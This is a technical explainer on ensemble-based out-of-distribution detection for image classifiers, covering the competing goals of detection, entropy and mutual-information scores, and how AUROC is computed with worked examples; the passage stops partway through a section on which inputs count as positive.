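# What ensemble-based out-of-distribution detectors rely on, and how they are evaluated

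## What is an ensemble-based out-of-distribution detector meant to detect?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. Most modern classifiers are neural networks, whose parameters are numbers learned from labelled examples. A network trained on photographs of cats and dogs computes one number per class, called a logit, for each new photograph. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum. This gives positive numbers that add up to one, such as 0.9 for cat and 0.1 for dog. The network's answer is the class with the larger number.

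A network trained to classify images as cat or dog cannot answer "neither". Given a photograph of an airplane, it still assigns cat and dog probabilities that sum to one, and one may be much higher than the other. An out-of-distribution detector is an extra check that tries to catch such cases by separating in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data, from out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a different one.

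An ensemble-based detector makes this check with several networks trained on the same task. Each network is a member of the ensemble. From the members' outputs the detector computes a single score, U(x), which is high when the combined prediction for input x is uncertain or when the members disagree. An operator picks a threshold t, and the rule, as Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *On the Usefulness of Deep Ensemble Diversity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write it, is:

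- if U(x) < t, treat x as ID and keep the classifier's answer;
- if U(x) ≥ t, flag x as OOD.

Some papers, *Vision Also You Need* (2026) among them, score confidence instead of uncertainty, which only turns the inequality round.

"A different distribution" is hard to define because almost any two collections of images differ in some way, and few of those differences are worth flagging.

### One cartoon cat, three verdicts

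If an ensemble is trained on ordinary photographs of cats and dogs, then a photograph of an airplane, a cartoon of a cat and a blurred photograph of a dog all differ from its typical training data. The airplane is an example of semantic shift, because its class is absent from the training data. The cartoon cat and the blurred dog are examples of covariate shift, because their classes are known but the appearance of the input, or the way it was acquired, has changed.

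*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) defines semantic shift as a change in which the training and test labels have no member in common. Under covariate shift, the distribution of images P(x) changes while P(y|x), the probability of each label given the image, stays the same. A photo blurred so heavily that nobody could tell whether it shows a dog or a cat doesn't fit this second definition, because P(y|x) has changed too.

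Researchers have built detectors for at least three purposes under the one name, and the cartoon cat gets a different verdict under each.

New-class detection aims to flag only semantic shift, meaning inputs from classes that were not in the training data. If a classifier was trained on photos of cats, the detector should not flag a cartoon cat, because its class is not new. This suits a developer who wants to collect unfamiliar categories and add them to the classifier. *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, a survey by Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021), describes this as the mainstream meaning of "out-of-distribution detection".

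Detecting changed appearance means flagging covariate shift. In the survey, this is called sensory anomaly detection. Its uses include industrial inspection and recognizing forged artworks. For this task, the detector should flag the cartoon cat even when the classifier labels it correctly.

Failure detection aims to flag whatever the classifier gets wrong. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky explain that, under this reading, an image counts as ID if the model classifies it correctly and as OOD if it does not. Whether the cartoon cat counts as OOD then depends on the ensemble, and retraining the ensemble can change the result. This reading also departs from the literal meaning of "distribution", since an ordinary photograph of a cat counts as OOD if the ensemble classifies it as a dog.

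| Input | New-class detection | Changed appearance | Failure detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of an airplane | Flag | Outside the task | Flag: no available answer is right |
| Cartoon of a cat | Accept | Flag | Flag only if the answer is "dog" |
| Blurred photograph of a dog | Accept | Flag | Flag only if the answer is "cat" |

Each goal has advocates. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger et al., 2022) argues that in most applications it is unrealistic to expect new classes to cause mistakes but changes in appearance to cause none. That is hard to dispute if the motive is safety. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), a collection of standard tests, keeps new classes as the target but offers a "full-spectrum" version that counts covariate-shifted images of known classes as in-distribution. The standard version leaves out images like the cartoon cat, so it doesn't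 penalize a detector that would wrongly reject them.

Medicine shows how much the choice depends on the application. The survey by Yang and colleagues defines OOD inputs, in its broadest formulation, as those to which a model "cannot or does not want to generalize", and gives medical image classification as a case where a model should be conservative and reject anything that deviates from the training distribution. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, list images from different hospitals among the inputs that a model should simply handle. They add that engineers build networks so that their predictions stay stable when appearance changes, and that using those same predictions to detect changed appearance works against that aim.

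The choice of goal also changes the measured results. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky averaged results over 13 single networks trained on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested no ensembles. They measured AUROC, the probability that a random out-of-distribution (OOD) image scores as more uncertain than a random in-distribution (ID) image, so 50% is chance. They scored sketches of known classes and photographs of new classes by the network's largest softmax probability. AUROC was 46.4% when all the sketches counted as ID and 76.8% when the misclassified sketches counted as OOD, although the images' scores were the same in both cases.

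Even the ranking of methods can depend on whether the goal is to detect new classes or failures. In a test of ordinary ImageNet photographs against images of new classes, a score based on the largest logit beat the largest softmax probability at new-class detection, by 80.5% to 79.8%, but lost at failure detection, by 84.1% to 86.9%. The logit score's small advantage came from ranking misclassified in-distribution images as more familiar, not from ranking new classes as less familiar. Failure detection requires misclassified images to be ranked as less familiar.

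It can also be unclear which classes the classifier has learned. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky describe a network trained to separate dogs from vehicles, which may in effect have learned to separate animals from vehicles. The training labels alone do not determine whether the learned class is "dog", which would make a cat a new class, or "animal", which would make a cat an unfamiliar form of a known class.

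### Near and far

Tests of new-class detection commonly grade the unfamiliar images as near OOD or far OOD. Near OOD inputs resemble the training data and far OOD inputs do not, which is why near OOD is usually the harder test. Beyond that, usage splits over what has to be similar:

- *Vision Also You Need* goes by the classes. A wolf is near for a classifier trained on dogs.
- *OpenOOD* (2022) reserves "near" for semantic shift alone and "far" for semantic shift combined with an obvious change of appearance. With the small colour photographs of CIFAR-100 as ID, the similar photographs of CIFAR-10 are near, and the handwritten digits of MNIST are far.
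- *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) counts both labels and style, and adds an "adjacent" grade for the closest overlap, such as the same face with a different expression.
- *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey arranged by task, grades by the degree of covariate shift.

These definitions can conflict. Suppose the airplane photograph comes from the same collection as the cats and dogs and has the same resolution and style. It is far OOD by distance between classes but near OOD by the *OpenOOD* definition, because only the class has changed. A good result on "far OOD" may therefore reflect either new content or the plain look of a scanned digit, so a reader needs to know which images the test used to interpret the result.

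### Where the method came from

The goal of out-of-distribution detection has been ambiguous since the term was coined. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) posed two problems: predicting whether a classifier will err on an input, and predicting whether the input comes from another distribution. They proposed the same score for both, the largest softmax probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits them with coining "out-of-distribution detection".

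Their results, which came from single networks rather than ensembles, explain why people thought a classifier's own probabilities might help detect out-of-distribution inputs. The probabilities were poor measures of confidence, but they could still rank inputs usefully. A classifier of handwritten digits gave its chosen digit an average probability of 91% when the input was random noise, and 92% when it was a typeset letter from the notMNIST collection. Genuine digits tended to score higher still, and ranking inputs by this probability separated digits from letters with an AUROC of 85%.

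Within months, Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016) introduced the ensemble version in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, published at NeurIPS in 2017. They trained several networks independently on the full training set, each with different random initial parameters and a different random order of examples. They averaged the networks' softmax outputs with equal weight and recommended using five networks by default. They also used adversarial training, which adds slightly perturbed copies of the training images, but described it as optional.

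"Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles" tested unknown classes by training networks on MNIST digits and showing them notMNIST letters. The entropy of the averaged prediction, which measures how evenly the probability spreads over the classes, stayed low for digits but rose for letters as the ensemble grew. It rose faster than under Monte Carlo dropout, which trains only one network and switches off random parts of it at test time. The results were similar when the known classes were house-number digits and the unknown ones were photographs of objects. When ImageNet was split into dogs (known) and everything else (unknown), uncertainty on the unknown classes also improved with ensemble size.

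Of these experiments, the dog experiment is the best test of new-class detection because its known and unknown images came from the same collection. In the letter experiment, the typeset letters differ from the handwritten digits in both style and class, so a detector could flag them for either reason.

### Why members might disagree

Xia and Bouganis explicitly set out the intuition behind using several networks. Training pushes every member towards the right labels on the same photographs, so the members have little room to differ on similar inputs. No training label constrains their answers on an airplane. Because they started from different random parameters, they may have learned different rules, and one may classify the airplane as a cat while another classifies it as a dog. Disagreement would then suggest that an input is far from the training data.

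The idea that ensemble members disagree more on inputs unlike their training data is a hypothesis, and the early evidence for it is suggestive at best. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues fitted five networks to 20 noisy points on a cubic curve and found that combining them helped most far from the points. They also noticed that their ensemble trained on digits agreed most on the letter "I", which looks like a 1, and disagreed more on letters unlike any digit. Their entropy plots are weaker evidence, because the entropy of an averaged prediction rises both when members disagree and when each member is unsure by itself. Xia and Bouganis observe that demonstrations of the hypothesis tend to use low-dimensional toy data, and they dispute that it holds for ImageNet-sized problems.

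An ensemble-based detector can fail if its members all learn the same rule, which could happen because they share their data, architecture and training objective. Li and colleagues point out that a cat-dog classifier may confidently misclassify an airplane if the airplane contains features that separate cats from dogs. Adding members will not help if they all rely on those features.

### Different seeds or different data

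The intuition assumes that all members are trained on the same data. This is true of deep ensembles as Lakshminarayanan and colleagues define them, whose members differ only in the random seeds that set their starting parameters and the order of their training data. However, many published "deep ensembles" have members trained on different data.

The usual substitute for a deep ensemble is a set of networks trained for cross-validation. A researcher divides the training data into, say, five parts, or folds, and trains five networks, each with a different fold left out, to estimate performance on the omitted data. These networks need no further training to be used as an ensemble, but their disagreement can partly reflect which fold each one missed. If nearly all the hairless cats are in one fold, the network trained without it may disagree with the others about a hairless cat, and the detector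 may flag the cat even though the training data included hairless cats.

*Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek et al., 2026) examined 14 papers on uncertainty in medical image segmentation, which assigns a class to each point of a scan. Seven papers mislabelled a cross-validation ensemble as a deep ensemble. Three labelled their cross-validation ensembles correctly, three trained real deep ensembles, and one varied the training loss.

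They then compared the two constructions, using five members each and the same architecture and training schedule. They used 19 pelvic MRI scans (GoldAtlas), 89 abdominal CT scans (CURVAS) and 749 photographs of the retina (RIGA), all annotated by several experts. The results below are multiplied by 100, with the fold ensemble first and the seed ensemble second.

| Measure | GoldAtlas | CURVAS | RIGA |
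|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation overlap (higher is better) | 84.6 / 85.2 | 93.5 / 93.6 | 93.1 / 93.2 |
| Calibration error (lower is better) | 19.3 / 16.7 | 19.6 / 18.3 | 19.9 / 17.9 |
| Error left after referring uncertain cases (lower is better) | 9.7 / 9.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 5.7 / 5.5 |
| Match with disagreement among experts (higher is better) | 54.4 / 54.5 | 50.3 / 49.2 | 73.7 / 72.9 |

Seed and fold ensembles were almost equally accurate. The seed ensembles were better calibrated on all three datasets, meaning that their stated probabilities were closer to how often they were correct. Kirscher and colleagues also conclude that seed ensembles are better at failure detection, which they measured by ranking cases by how much the members disagreed and referring those with the most disagreement to a human. That advantage is small, and the paper marks none of the three differences as statistically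 significant. On CURVAS and RIGA, the fold ensembles matched the disagreements among experts slightly better. Kirscher and colleagues therefore recommend seed ensembles for calibration and failure detection and fold ensembles for modelling ambiguous annotations.

The comparison confounds the amount of data each member trained on with whether members shared the same data, because each fold member trained on 80% of the data and each seed member on all of it. Training five seeds on one fixed 80% subset would have separated the two effects. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues had found a related problem in classification, where performance fell when they trained members on random resamples of the data, each containing only about 63% of the distinct examples.

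There is less evidence for OOD inputs. Kirscher and colleagues held out 23 CT cases with cysts and other contour-altering disease, 95 retinal images from another eye centre, and four MRI patients from another site. Differences between ensembles built from seeds and from folds were mostly modest, and neither was better throughout. These tests measured the quality of segmentation and uncertainty estimates on the shifted cases, not whether a score could distinguish shifted cases from familiar ones. They therefore don't establish whether seeds or folds make the better OOD detector, in segmentation or in classification.

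## How do disagreement and entropy become a detection score?

An ensemble of five networks trained to tell cats from dogs gives five pairs of probabilities for each photograph. A detector compares a single number, U(x), with a threshold, so its developer must choose a formula that combines the five pairs into one score. This choice can change whether the detector flags a photograph as out-of-distribution, because the same outputs can score near the maximum under one formula and near zero under another.

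### Entropy before and after averaging

Most of the formulas start from entropy. If a prediction p gives class k the probability p(k), its entropy is

H(p) = −Σₖ p(k) ln p(k)

where ln is the natural logarithm and Σₖ adds up the terms for all classes. A class with probability zero adds nothing. The quantity −ln p(k) is small for a likely class and large for an unlikely one, so it measures how surprising it would be to learn that k is the true label. Entropy is the surprise to expect on average if the stated probabilities are right.

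A prediction of (1, 0), which gives cat a probability of 1, has an entropy of 0. A prediction of (0.99, 0.01) has an entropy of 0.99 × 0.010 + 0.01 × 4.605 = 0.056. The maximum for two classes is ln 2, or 0.693, reached at (0.5, 0.5), and the maximum for K classes is ln K. Some papers use base-2 logarithms and give entropy in bits. One bit equals 0.693 natural units, so changing the base doesn't affect how entropy ranks inputs.

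A single network has one entropy per input. An ensemble has two, because its developer can average the predictions before or after taking the entropy. Write M for the number of members, pₘ for the prediction of member m, and p̄ for the average of all M predictions. Then:

- ensemble entropy is H(p̄), the entropy of the averaged prediction;
- average entropy is (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ), the mean of the members' own entropies.

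Mutual information is the difference between them, which gives the decomposition

ensemble entropy = average entropy + mutual information.

Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, trace its use in machine learning to two 2018 papers. It is still common. For example, *probly* (2026), a software library and benchmark, applies it to ensembles of ten networks.

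### Why the difference measures disagreement

Subtracting one entropy from another does not obviously measure disagreement. The link is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one prediction lies from another:

KL(p‖q) = Σₖ p(k) ln [p(k)/q(k)]

It is zero when p and q are identical and positive otherwise. To measure how much the members differ, take the KL divergence of each member from the averaged prediction, then take the mean over the members:

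(1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln [pₘ(k)/p̄(k)]

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so this expression splits into two parts:

- (1/M) Σₘ Σₖ pₘ(k) ln pₘ(k), which is the average entropy with a minus sign;
- −Σₖ [(1/M) Σₘ pₘ(k)] ln p̄(k). The square bracket is just p̄(k), so this part is the ensemble entropy.

Mutual information is the entropy of the ensemble's average prediction minus the average entropy of the members' predictions. It equals the mean KL divergence of the members' predictions from their average, so it is never negative and is zero only when all members give the same prediction. *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Wimmer, Sale and colleagues, 2022) notes that for a finite ensemble this is the same quantity as the Jensen-Shannon divergence, the name some papers use.

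Four cases with two members and two classes show what each term responds to. Each bracket gives one member's probabilities for cat and dog.

| Members' predictions | Ensemble entropy | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agreement: (0.99, 0.01) and (0.99, 0.01) | 0.056 | 0.056 | 0 |
| Shared doubt: (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.5) | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Hesitant disagreement: (0.6, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.6) | 0.693 | 0.673 | 0.020 |
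| Confident disagreement: (0.99, 0.01) and (0.01, 0.99) | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |

The averaged prediction is (0.5, 0.5) in every case except confident agreement, so the other three cases have the same ensemble entropy. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at 0.3. A detector that uses ensemble entropy flags all three. One that uses average entropy flags shared doubt and hesitant disagreement, but accepts the input on which the members confidently predict different classes. One that uses mutual information flags only that input.

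An input on which both members confidently answer "cat" gets a low value from all three formulas, even if it shows an airplane.

### Why unsure members cannot disagree much

In the hesitant case, the members choose different classes, yet mutual information is only 0.020. Mutual information is the ensemble entropy minus the members' average entropy, and ensemble entropy cannot exceed ln K for K classes. With two classes and an average entropy of 0.673, mutual information can be at most 0.693 − 0.673 = 0.020. As Xia and Bouganis put it, the members have to disagree confidently for the ensemble to be diverse.

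Ensemble size also limits mutual information, which is at most ln M for M members. The averaged probability p̄(k) includes member m's own share, so it is at least pₘ(k)/M, and the ratio inside the KL divergence is therefore at most M. Xia and Bouganis trained five networks on a problem with 200 classes, where mutual information is at most ln 5, or 1.61, while average entropy can in principle reach ln 200, or 5.30. In such a problem, average entropy can vary much more than mutual information and can dominate their sum.

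An unfamiliar input raises mutual information if the ensemble members give confident but conflicting answers. If all the members are unsure, the input raises their average entropy, which limits how high mutual information can be. Only tests on real images can show which case is more common.

### The other scores in use

Higher ensemble entropy, average entropy or mutual information suggests an OOD input. Four other scores are common, and for one of them a lower value suggests an OOD input.

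**Maximum softmax probability**, Hendrycks and Gimpel's score for single networks, can be applied to an ensemble by taking the largest probability in the averaged prediction p̄. A high value suggests a familiar input, so a developer reverses the score to use it as U(x), for instance by subtracting it from one, as *Robustness Quantification and Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) does. The reversed score ranks inputs exactly as ensemble entropy does when there are two classes, but the rankings can differ when there are three or more. For example, (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same top probability, but their entropies are 0.693 and 1.040.

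**Prediction variance** is the variance of the members' probabilities for each class, summed over the classes. A higher value means more disagreement. *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025), which applies ensembles to forecasting El Niño, gives the range as 0 to (K−1)/K for K classes. It also relates prediction variance to the Brier score, which measures error as the squared distance between a prediction and the true label. On each input, the variance equals how much lower the averaged prediction's Brier score is than the members' mean Brier score. This holds whatever the true label is, so the variance can be computed without it.

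*Semi-supervised novelty detection using ensembles with regularized disagreement* (Țifrea, Stavarache and Yang, 2022) scores an input by average pairwise disagreement, which is the total variation distance between two members' predictions, averaged over all pairs. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two members' predicted class probabilities. The score is 0 when all members make identical predictions and 1 when no two members give any probability to the same class. A higher score suggests an OOD input.

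Xia and Bouganis average the energy over the ensemble's members. Each member's energy is U = −ln Σₖ exp(vₖ), where vₖ is its logit for class k, so the score uses logits instead of softmax probabilities. Large logits give a low energy, so a higher energy suggests an OOD input.

In the cat-dog cases, the scores that depend only on probabilities take these values:

| Case | Top probability of the average | Prediction variance | Pairwise disagreement |
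|---|---|---|---|
| Confident agreement | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Shared doubt | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Hesitant disagreement | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| Confident disagreement | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.98 |

Prediction variance, pairwise distance and mutual information all measure how far the members differ, but pairwise distance gives relatively more weight to small differences. When members lean only slightly in different directions, the pairwise distance is about 20% of what it is when they disagree confidently. The corresponding figure is about 4% for prediction variance and 3% for mutual information.

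That table omits energy because energy depends on the overall level of the logits, which softmax discards. Adding 10 to both of a network's logits leaves its softmax output unchanged but lowers its energy by 10. Logits of (4.6, 0) give probabilities of about (0.99, 0.01) and an energy of −4.61, while logits of (5, 5) give (0.5, 0.5) and an energy of −5.69. The evenly split input is therefore the more familiar of the two by energy but the less familiar by entropy.

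Papers use different names for the same quantities. Gillis and Trappenberg write "predictive entropy" for ensemble entropy and "expected entropy" for average entropy. In work on active learning, where a model helps to choose which examples people should label next, mutual information is called BALD. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) calls mutual information "predictive variance", although it is a difference between entropies, not a variance. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* (2025) lists the variance of the members' top probabilities as a measure of diversity. That variance is zero when one member gives "cat" a probability of 0.99 and the other gives "dog" 0.99, because their top probabilities are equal. Readers comparing two papers have to check the formulas, since "variance" can mean three different things.

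### Averaging first or scoring first

Much of the difference between these scores depends on whether the members' predictions are averaged before scoring or scored individually and then averaged. Under confident disagreement, averaging first gives the prediction (0.5, 0.5), which has a top probability of 0.5 and an entropy of 0.693, the maximum for two classes. Scoring first gives each member an entropy of 0.056 and a top probability of 0.99. The averages are the same, so the input looks almost certain. For entropy, the difference between the two results equals the mutual information.

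Energy behaves in the same way. If two members' logits are (4.6, 0) and (0, 4.6), each member has an energy of −4.61, so their average energy is also −4.61. Averaging the logits first gives (2.3, 2.3) and a higher energy of −2.99, which suggests more strongly that the input is out-of-distribution.

Some detectors score each ensemble member separately, as if it were its own detector, and then average the scores. If the score treats all classes alike, the average doesn't depend on whether the members prefer the same class. For example, swapping one member's outputs for cat and dog changes neither the average entropy nor the average energy.

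Averaging the members' predictions before computing entropy can produce the same prediction when the members are all unsure as when they confidently disagree. Țifrea and colleagues object to ensemble entropy for this reason. Their sketch shows several straight decision boundaries that spread out across a plane. Ensemble entropy flags a band around the averaged boundary, including familiar points near it, while pairwise disagreement flags the regions where the boundaries diverge.

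The ensembles that Țifrea and colleagues train are unusually well suited to a disagreement score. They take a batch of unlabelled images, some familiar and some from new classes, and train each member to give the whole batch a single label, different from the other members' labels. They stop training before the members learn the wrong labels for the familiar images, so the members disagree mainly on the new classes. Țifrea and colleagues warn that networks that differ only in their random seeds often end up very similar, in which case pairwise disagreement can be the worse choice. If the members are identical, their pairwise disagreement is zero for every input, so the score can't separate familiar inputs from new ones.

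### Aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty

Researchers usually interpret the average entropy in this decomposition as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the data. For example, a heavily blurred photograph may fit a cat and a dog equally well, and training on more photographs would not settle which it shows. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more training data can reduce it.

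*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains why average entropy is used. If we fix one network, there is no doubt about which network is right, so any entropy left in its prediction is doubt about the label. We don't know which network to fix, so we average the entropy over all of them. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that mutual information is the amount by which uncertainty about the label would fall if we learned the right parameters. Under confident disagreement, learning which member to trust would cut the entropy from 0.693 to 0.056, so the mutual information is 0.637.

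*JUCAL* (2026) extends the contrast to any number of classes. If every member spreads its probability evenly across the classes, the uncertainty is aleatoric. If each member is certain of one class and the members are split equally among the classes, the uncertainty is epistemic. The averaged prediction is uniform in both cases.

If an ensemble has never learned about airplanes, its uncertainty about a photograph of one should come from missing knowledge rather than an ambiguous image. Gillis and Trappenberg accordingly describe OOD inputs as those for which epistemic uncertainty should be highest. Mutual information would therefore be a natural OOD score if it measured epistemic uncertainty, but there are several reasons to doubt that it does.

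The entropy decomposition holds for any set of predictions, but interpreting mutual information as epistemic uncertainty depends on Bayesian assumptions. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* calls mutual information a fundamentally Bayesian quantity because it treats the network's parameters as random. A Bayesian starts with a prior, a distribution over parameters, and updates it on the training data. *Uncertainty Quantification and Data Efficiency in AI* adds that mutual information is meaningful as epistemic uncertainty only if the prior and the model of the data are well specified. However, training a deep ensemble doesn't require specifying a prior. Xia and Bouganis use the Bayesian notation because it provides convenient measures, and they leave open how well the approximation holds.

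Wimmer and colleagues argue that even under those assumptions, mutual information measures conflict rather than ignorance. They represent complete ignorance about an input by treating every probability of "cat" from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. Epistemic uncertainty should then be at its maximum, but mutual information is only 28% of its maximum, and average entropy accounts for the rest. Mutual information reaches its maximum when only two possibilities remain, certainly a cat or certainly a dog, even though every probability in between has been ruled out.

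Mutual information depends on where the plausible probabilities lie as well as how widely they spread. In a two-class problem, it is 0.039 bits when they are spread evenly from 0.3 to 0.7, and 0.043 bits when they are spread evenly from 0.45 to 0.85, an interval of the same width.

Their experiments test the labels on classifiers, including ensembles of ten networks, trained on between 1% and 100% of the training images in MNIST and CIFAR-10. Training on more of a dataset does not make its images less ambiguous, so a measure of aleatoric uncertainty should not fall. Average entropy started high and fell in three of the four combinations of dataset and method, so at least part of it evidently reflected how little the networks had learned.

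They also trained networks to tell tall rectangles from wide ones and then showed them irregular polygons, which belonged to neither class. In the deep ensemble, both average entropy and mutual information rose. With a Laplace approximation, which builds its many predictions from a single trained network, almost all of the increase was in mutual information. The inputs were of the same kind, so the split between "aleatoric" and "epistemic" uncertainty depended on the method that produced the predictions. This is a small synthetic test, but it shows that average entropy can rise on an unfamiliar class.

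That result contradicts the widely repeated claim that epistemic uncertainty increases on inputs far from the training data and aleatoric uncertainty does not. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal made this claim in a 2017 paper on computer vision. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) list it among the misleading implications of the usual view, and argue that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" now refer to too many different quantities. Gillis and Trappenberg still organize their survey around the decomposition, but concede that it is a modelling convention and not a property of the data.

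### Which measure fits which purpose

Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues (2023), in *Introducing an Improved Information-Theoretic Measure of Predictive Uncertainty*, keep the idea of a decomposition but change the measure. They object that mutual information compares each member with the averaged prediction as if the average were the truth, which it need not be. When two members confidently disagree, the average is (0.5, 0.5), which neither member predicts. Their measure instead compares the members with one another, averaging the KL divergence over all ordered pairs. This expected pairwise KL divergence equals mutual information plus the mean KL divergence of the average from each member, so it is never smaller than mutual information.

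For the confident pair, the new measure is 2.25, of which 0.64 is mutual information. Its drawback is that it has no upper limit, so a single near-zero probability can dominate the score. If (0.99, 0.01) becomes (0.9999, 0.0001), and the other member changes to match, mutual information rises only from 0.64 to 0.69, but the pairwise measure doubles to 4.60. Gillis and Trappenberg describe a bounded alternative that applies the Jensen-Shannon divergence to each pair. They do not claim that it detects OOD inputs better, and say that the best measure depends on the ensemble and the kind of shift. All pairwise measures also require more computation, since ten members form 45 distinct pairs.

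*On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by the same group, treats the rival formulas as measures of different things. It starts from cross-entropy, the average surprise when labels follow one prediction and the observer relies on another. The ideal measure would be the cross-entropy between the model that makes the prediction and the true process behind the data. That process is unknown, so a researcher must choose a stand-in for it, and must also specify which model makes the prediction. Each choice has three options, which gives nine measures.

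The scheme shows that the split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty is partly a matter of convention. If the averaged prediction is both the prediction in use and the stand-in for the truth, the epistemic term is zero and all the ensemble entropy counts as aleatoric. If a randomly chosen member makes the prediction instead, the same ensemble entropy splits into average entropy, which is aleatoric, and mutual information, which is epistemic, even though the input and the networks haven't changed.

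The paper recommends matching the measure to the model that predicts, and tests this on selective prediction, where a system answers only the inputs it is most certain about. Scores are areas under the curve of accuracy against the share of inputs rejected, so higher is better. Matching clearly helped only when the ensemble's average made the predictions. In that case, a measure built for the whole ensemble scored 90.30%, compared with 89.46% for one built around a single network. When a single network made the predictions, the measure built around it scored 88.24% and the ensemble measure scored 88.22%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

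Results conflict on how well epistemic uncertainty works in active learning, where it should be most useful because it identifies the examples from which a model could still learn. Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing examples by mutual information, which measures epistemic uncertainty, worked better than choosing them by the entropy of the averaged prediction. Schweighofer and colleagues, using ensembles of five models, found the two about equal on handwritten digits. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, they found that mutual information did worse than both the entropy of the averaged prediction and the average entropy of the models' individual predictions.

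Bickford Smith and colleagues propose to settle the choice by starting from the decision that the prediction will inform. A loss function measures how bad each mistake would be, and the prediction's uncertainty is the expected loss of the best available action. This is the variance when the task is to guess a number and the loss is the squared error, and the entropy when the task is to state probabilities and the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability given to the true label. By the same reasoning, the uncertainty of a classifier that loses one point for each wrong answer is one minus its largest probability.

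The recipe gives different results for two of the goals called OOD detection. For failure detection, it supports using one minus the top probability of the averaged prediction, which is the ensemble's estimate of its chance of error. That estimate assumes that one of the available classes is correct. For new-class detection, the decision is whether to flag the input, and the loss depends on whether the input's true class is among those available. If the members can only predict "cat" or "dog", no loss defined on those two labels yields a score for whether the input is neither. Entropy, mutual information and energy can be used instead, but the case for using them to find new classes rests on their performance in tests, not on their derivation.

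## How is AUROC computed, and what does it leave out?

An ensemble's developer needs to know how well its score U(x) separates familiar inputs from out-of-distribution (OOD) ones. Accuracy measures this poorly, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out when they proposed the standard tests. If 1% of inputs are OOD, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Accuracy also depends on where the operator sets the threshold.

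Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which combines the results at every threshold. AUROC has since become nearly universal. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) reviewed the metrics in use and found no work on OOD detection that left it out.

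### Sweeping the threshold, counting the pairs

AUROC needs two test sets, one in-distribution (ID) and one OOD, and a score for every input in both. Suppose an ensemble gives four ID images the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, and four OOD images the scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. The detector flags an image when its score is at least t. Start with t above 0.9, where the detector flags nothing, and lower it past one score at a time:

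| Threshold t | Share of ID images flagged | Share of OOD images flagged |
|---|---|---|
| above 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 0.4 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 0.3 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots the right-hand column against the middle one. It goes up by 0.25 each time the threshold passes an OOD score and right by 0.25 each time it passes an ID score. Each step to the right adds a strip to the area under the curve. The four strips have heights of 0.50, 0.75, 1 and 1, so the area is 0.25 × (0.50 + 0.75 + 1 + 1) = 0.8125.

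Each strip belongs to one ID image, and its height is the share of OOD images that score higher than it. The image at 0.6 has two OOD images above it, the image at 0.4 has three, and the other two have all four. Adding the strips is therefore the same as counting the pairs in which the OOD image scores higher than the ID image. There are 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 such pairs out of 16, which gives 0.8125. This is why AUROC equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input.

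If the OOD score of 0.5 changes to 0.4, it ties with an ID image. That OOD image still scores above the ID images at 0.1 and 0.2, but its pair with the ID image at 0.4 counts as one half. The total falls to 12.5 of 16, or 0.781. In the sweep, the threshold passes both tied images at once, so the curve moves diagonally. The formula in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* multiplies each step to the right by the average of the heights before and after it, which gives a tie the same half credit.

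Only the order of the scores matters in this calculation. Doubling every score changes no pair and leaves AUROC as it was.

### Which inputs count as positive

ROC curves come from binary classification, where one class is called "positive". The true positive rate is the share of positives that the system identifies, and the false positive rate is the share of negatives that it wrongly labels positive. Researchers on OOD detection disagree about whether ID or OOD inputs should be the positive class, and Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found papers that don't specify which they use.

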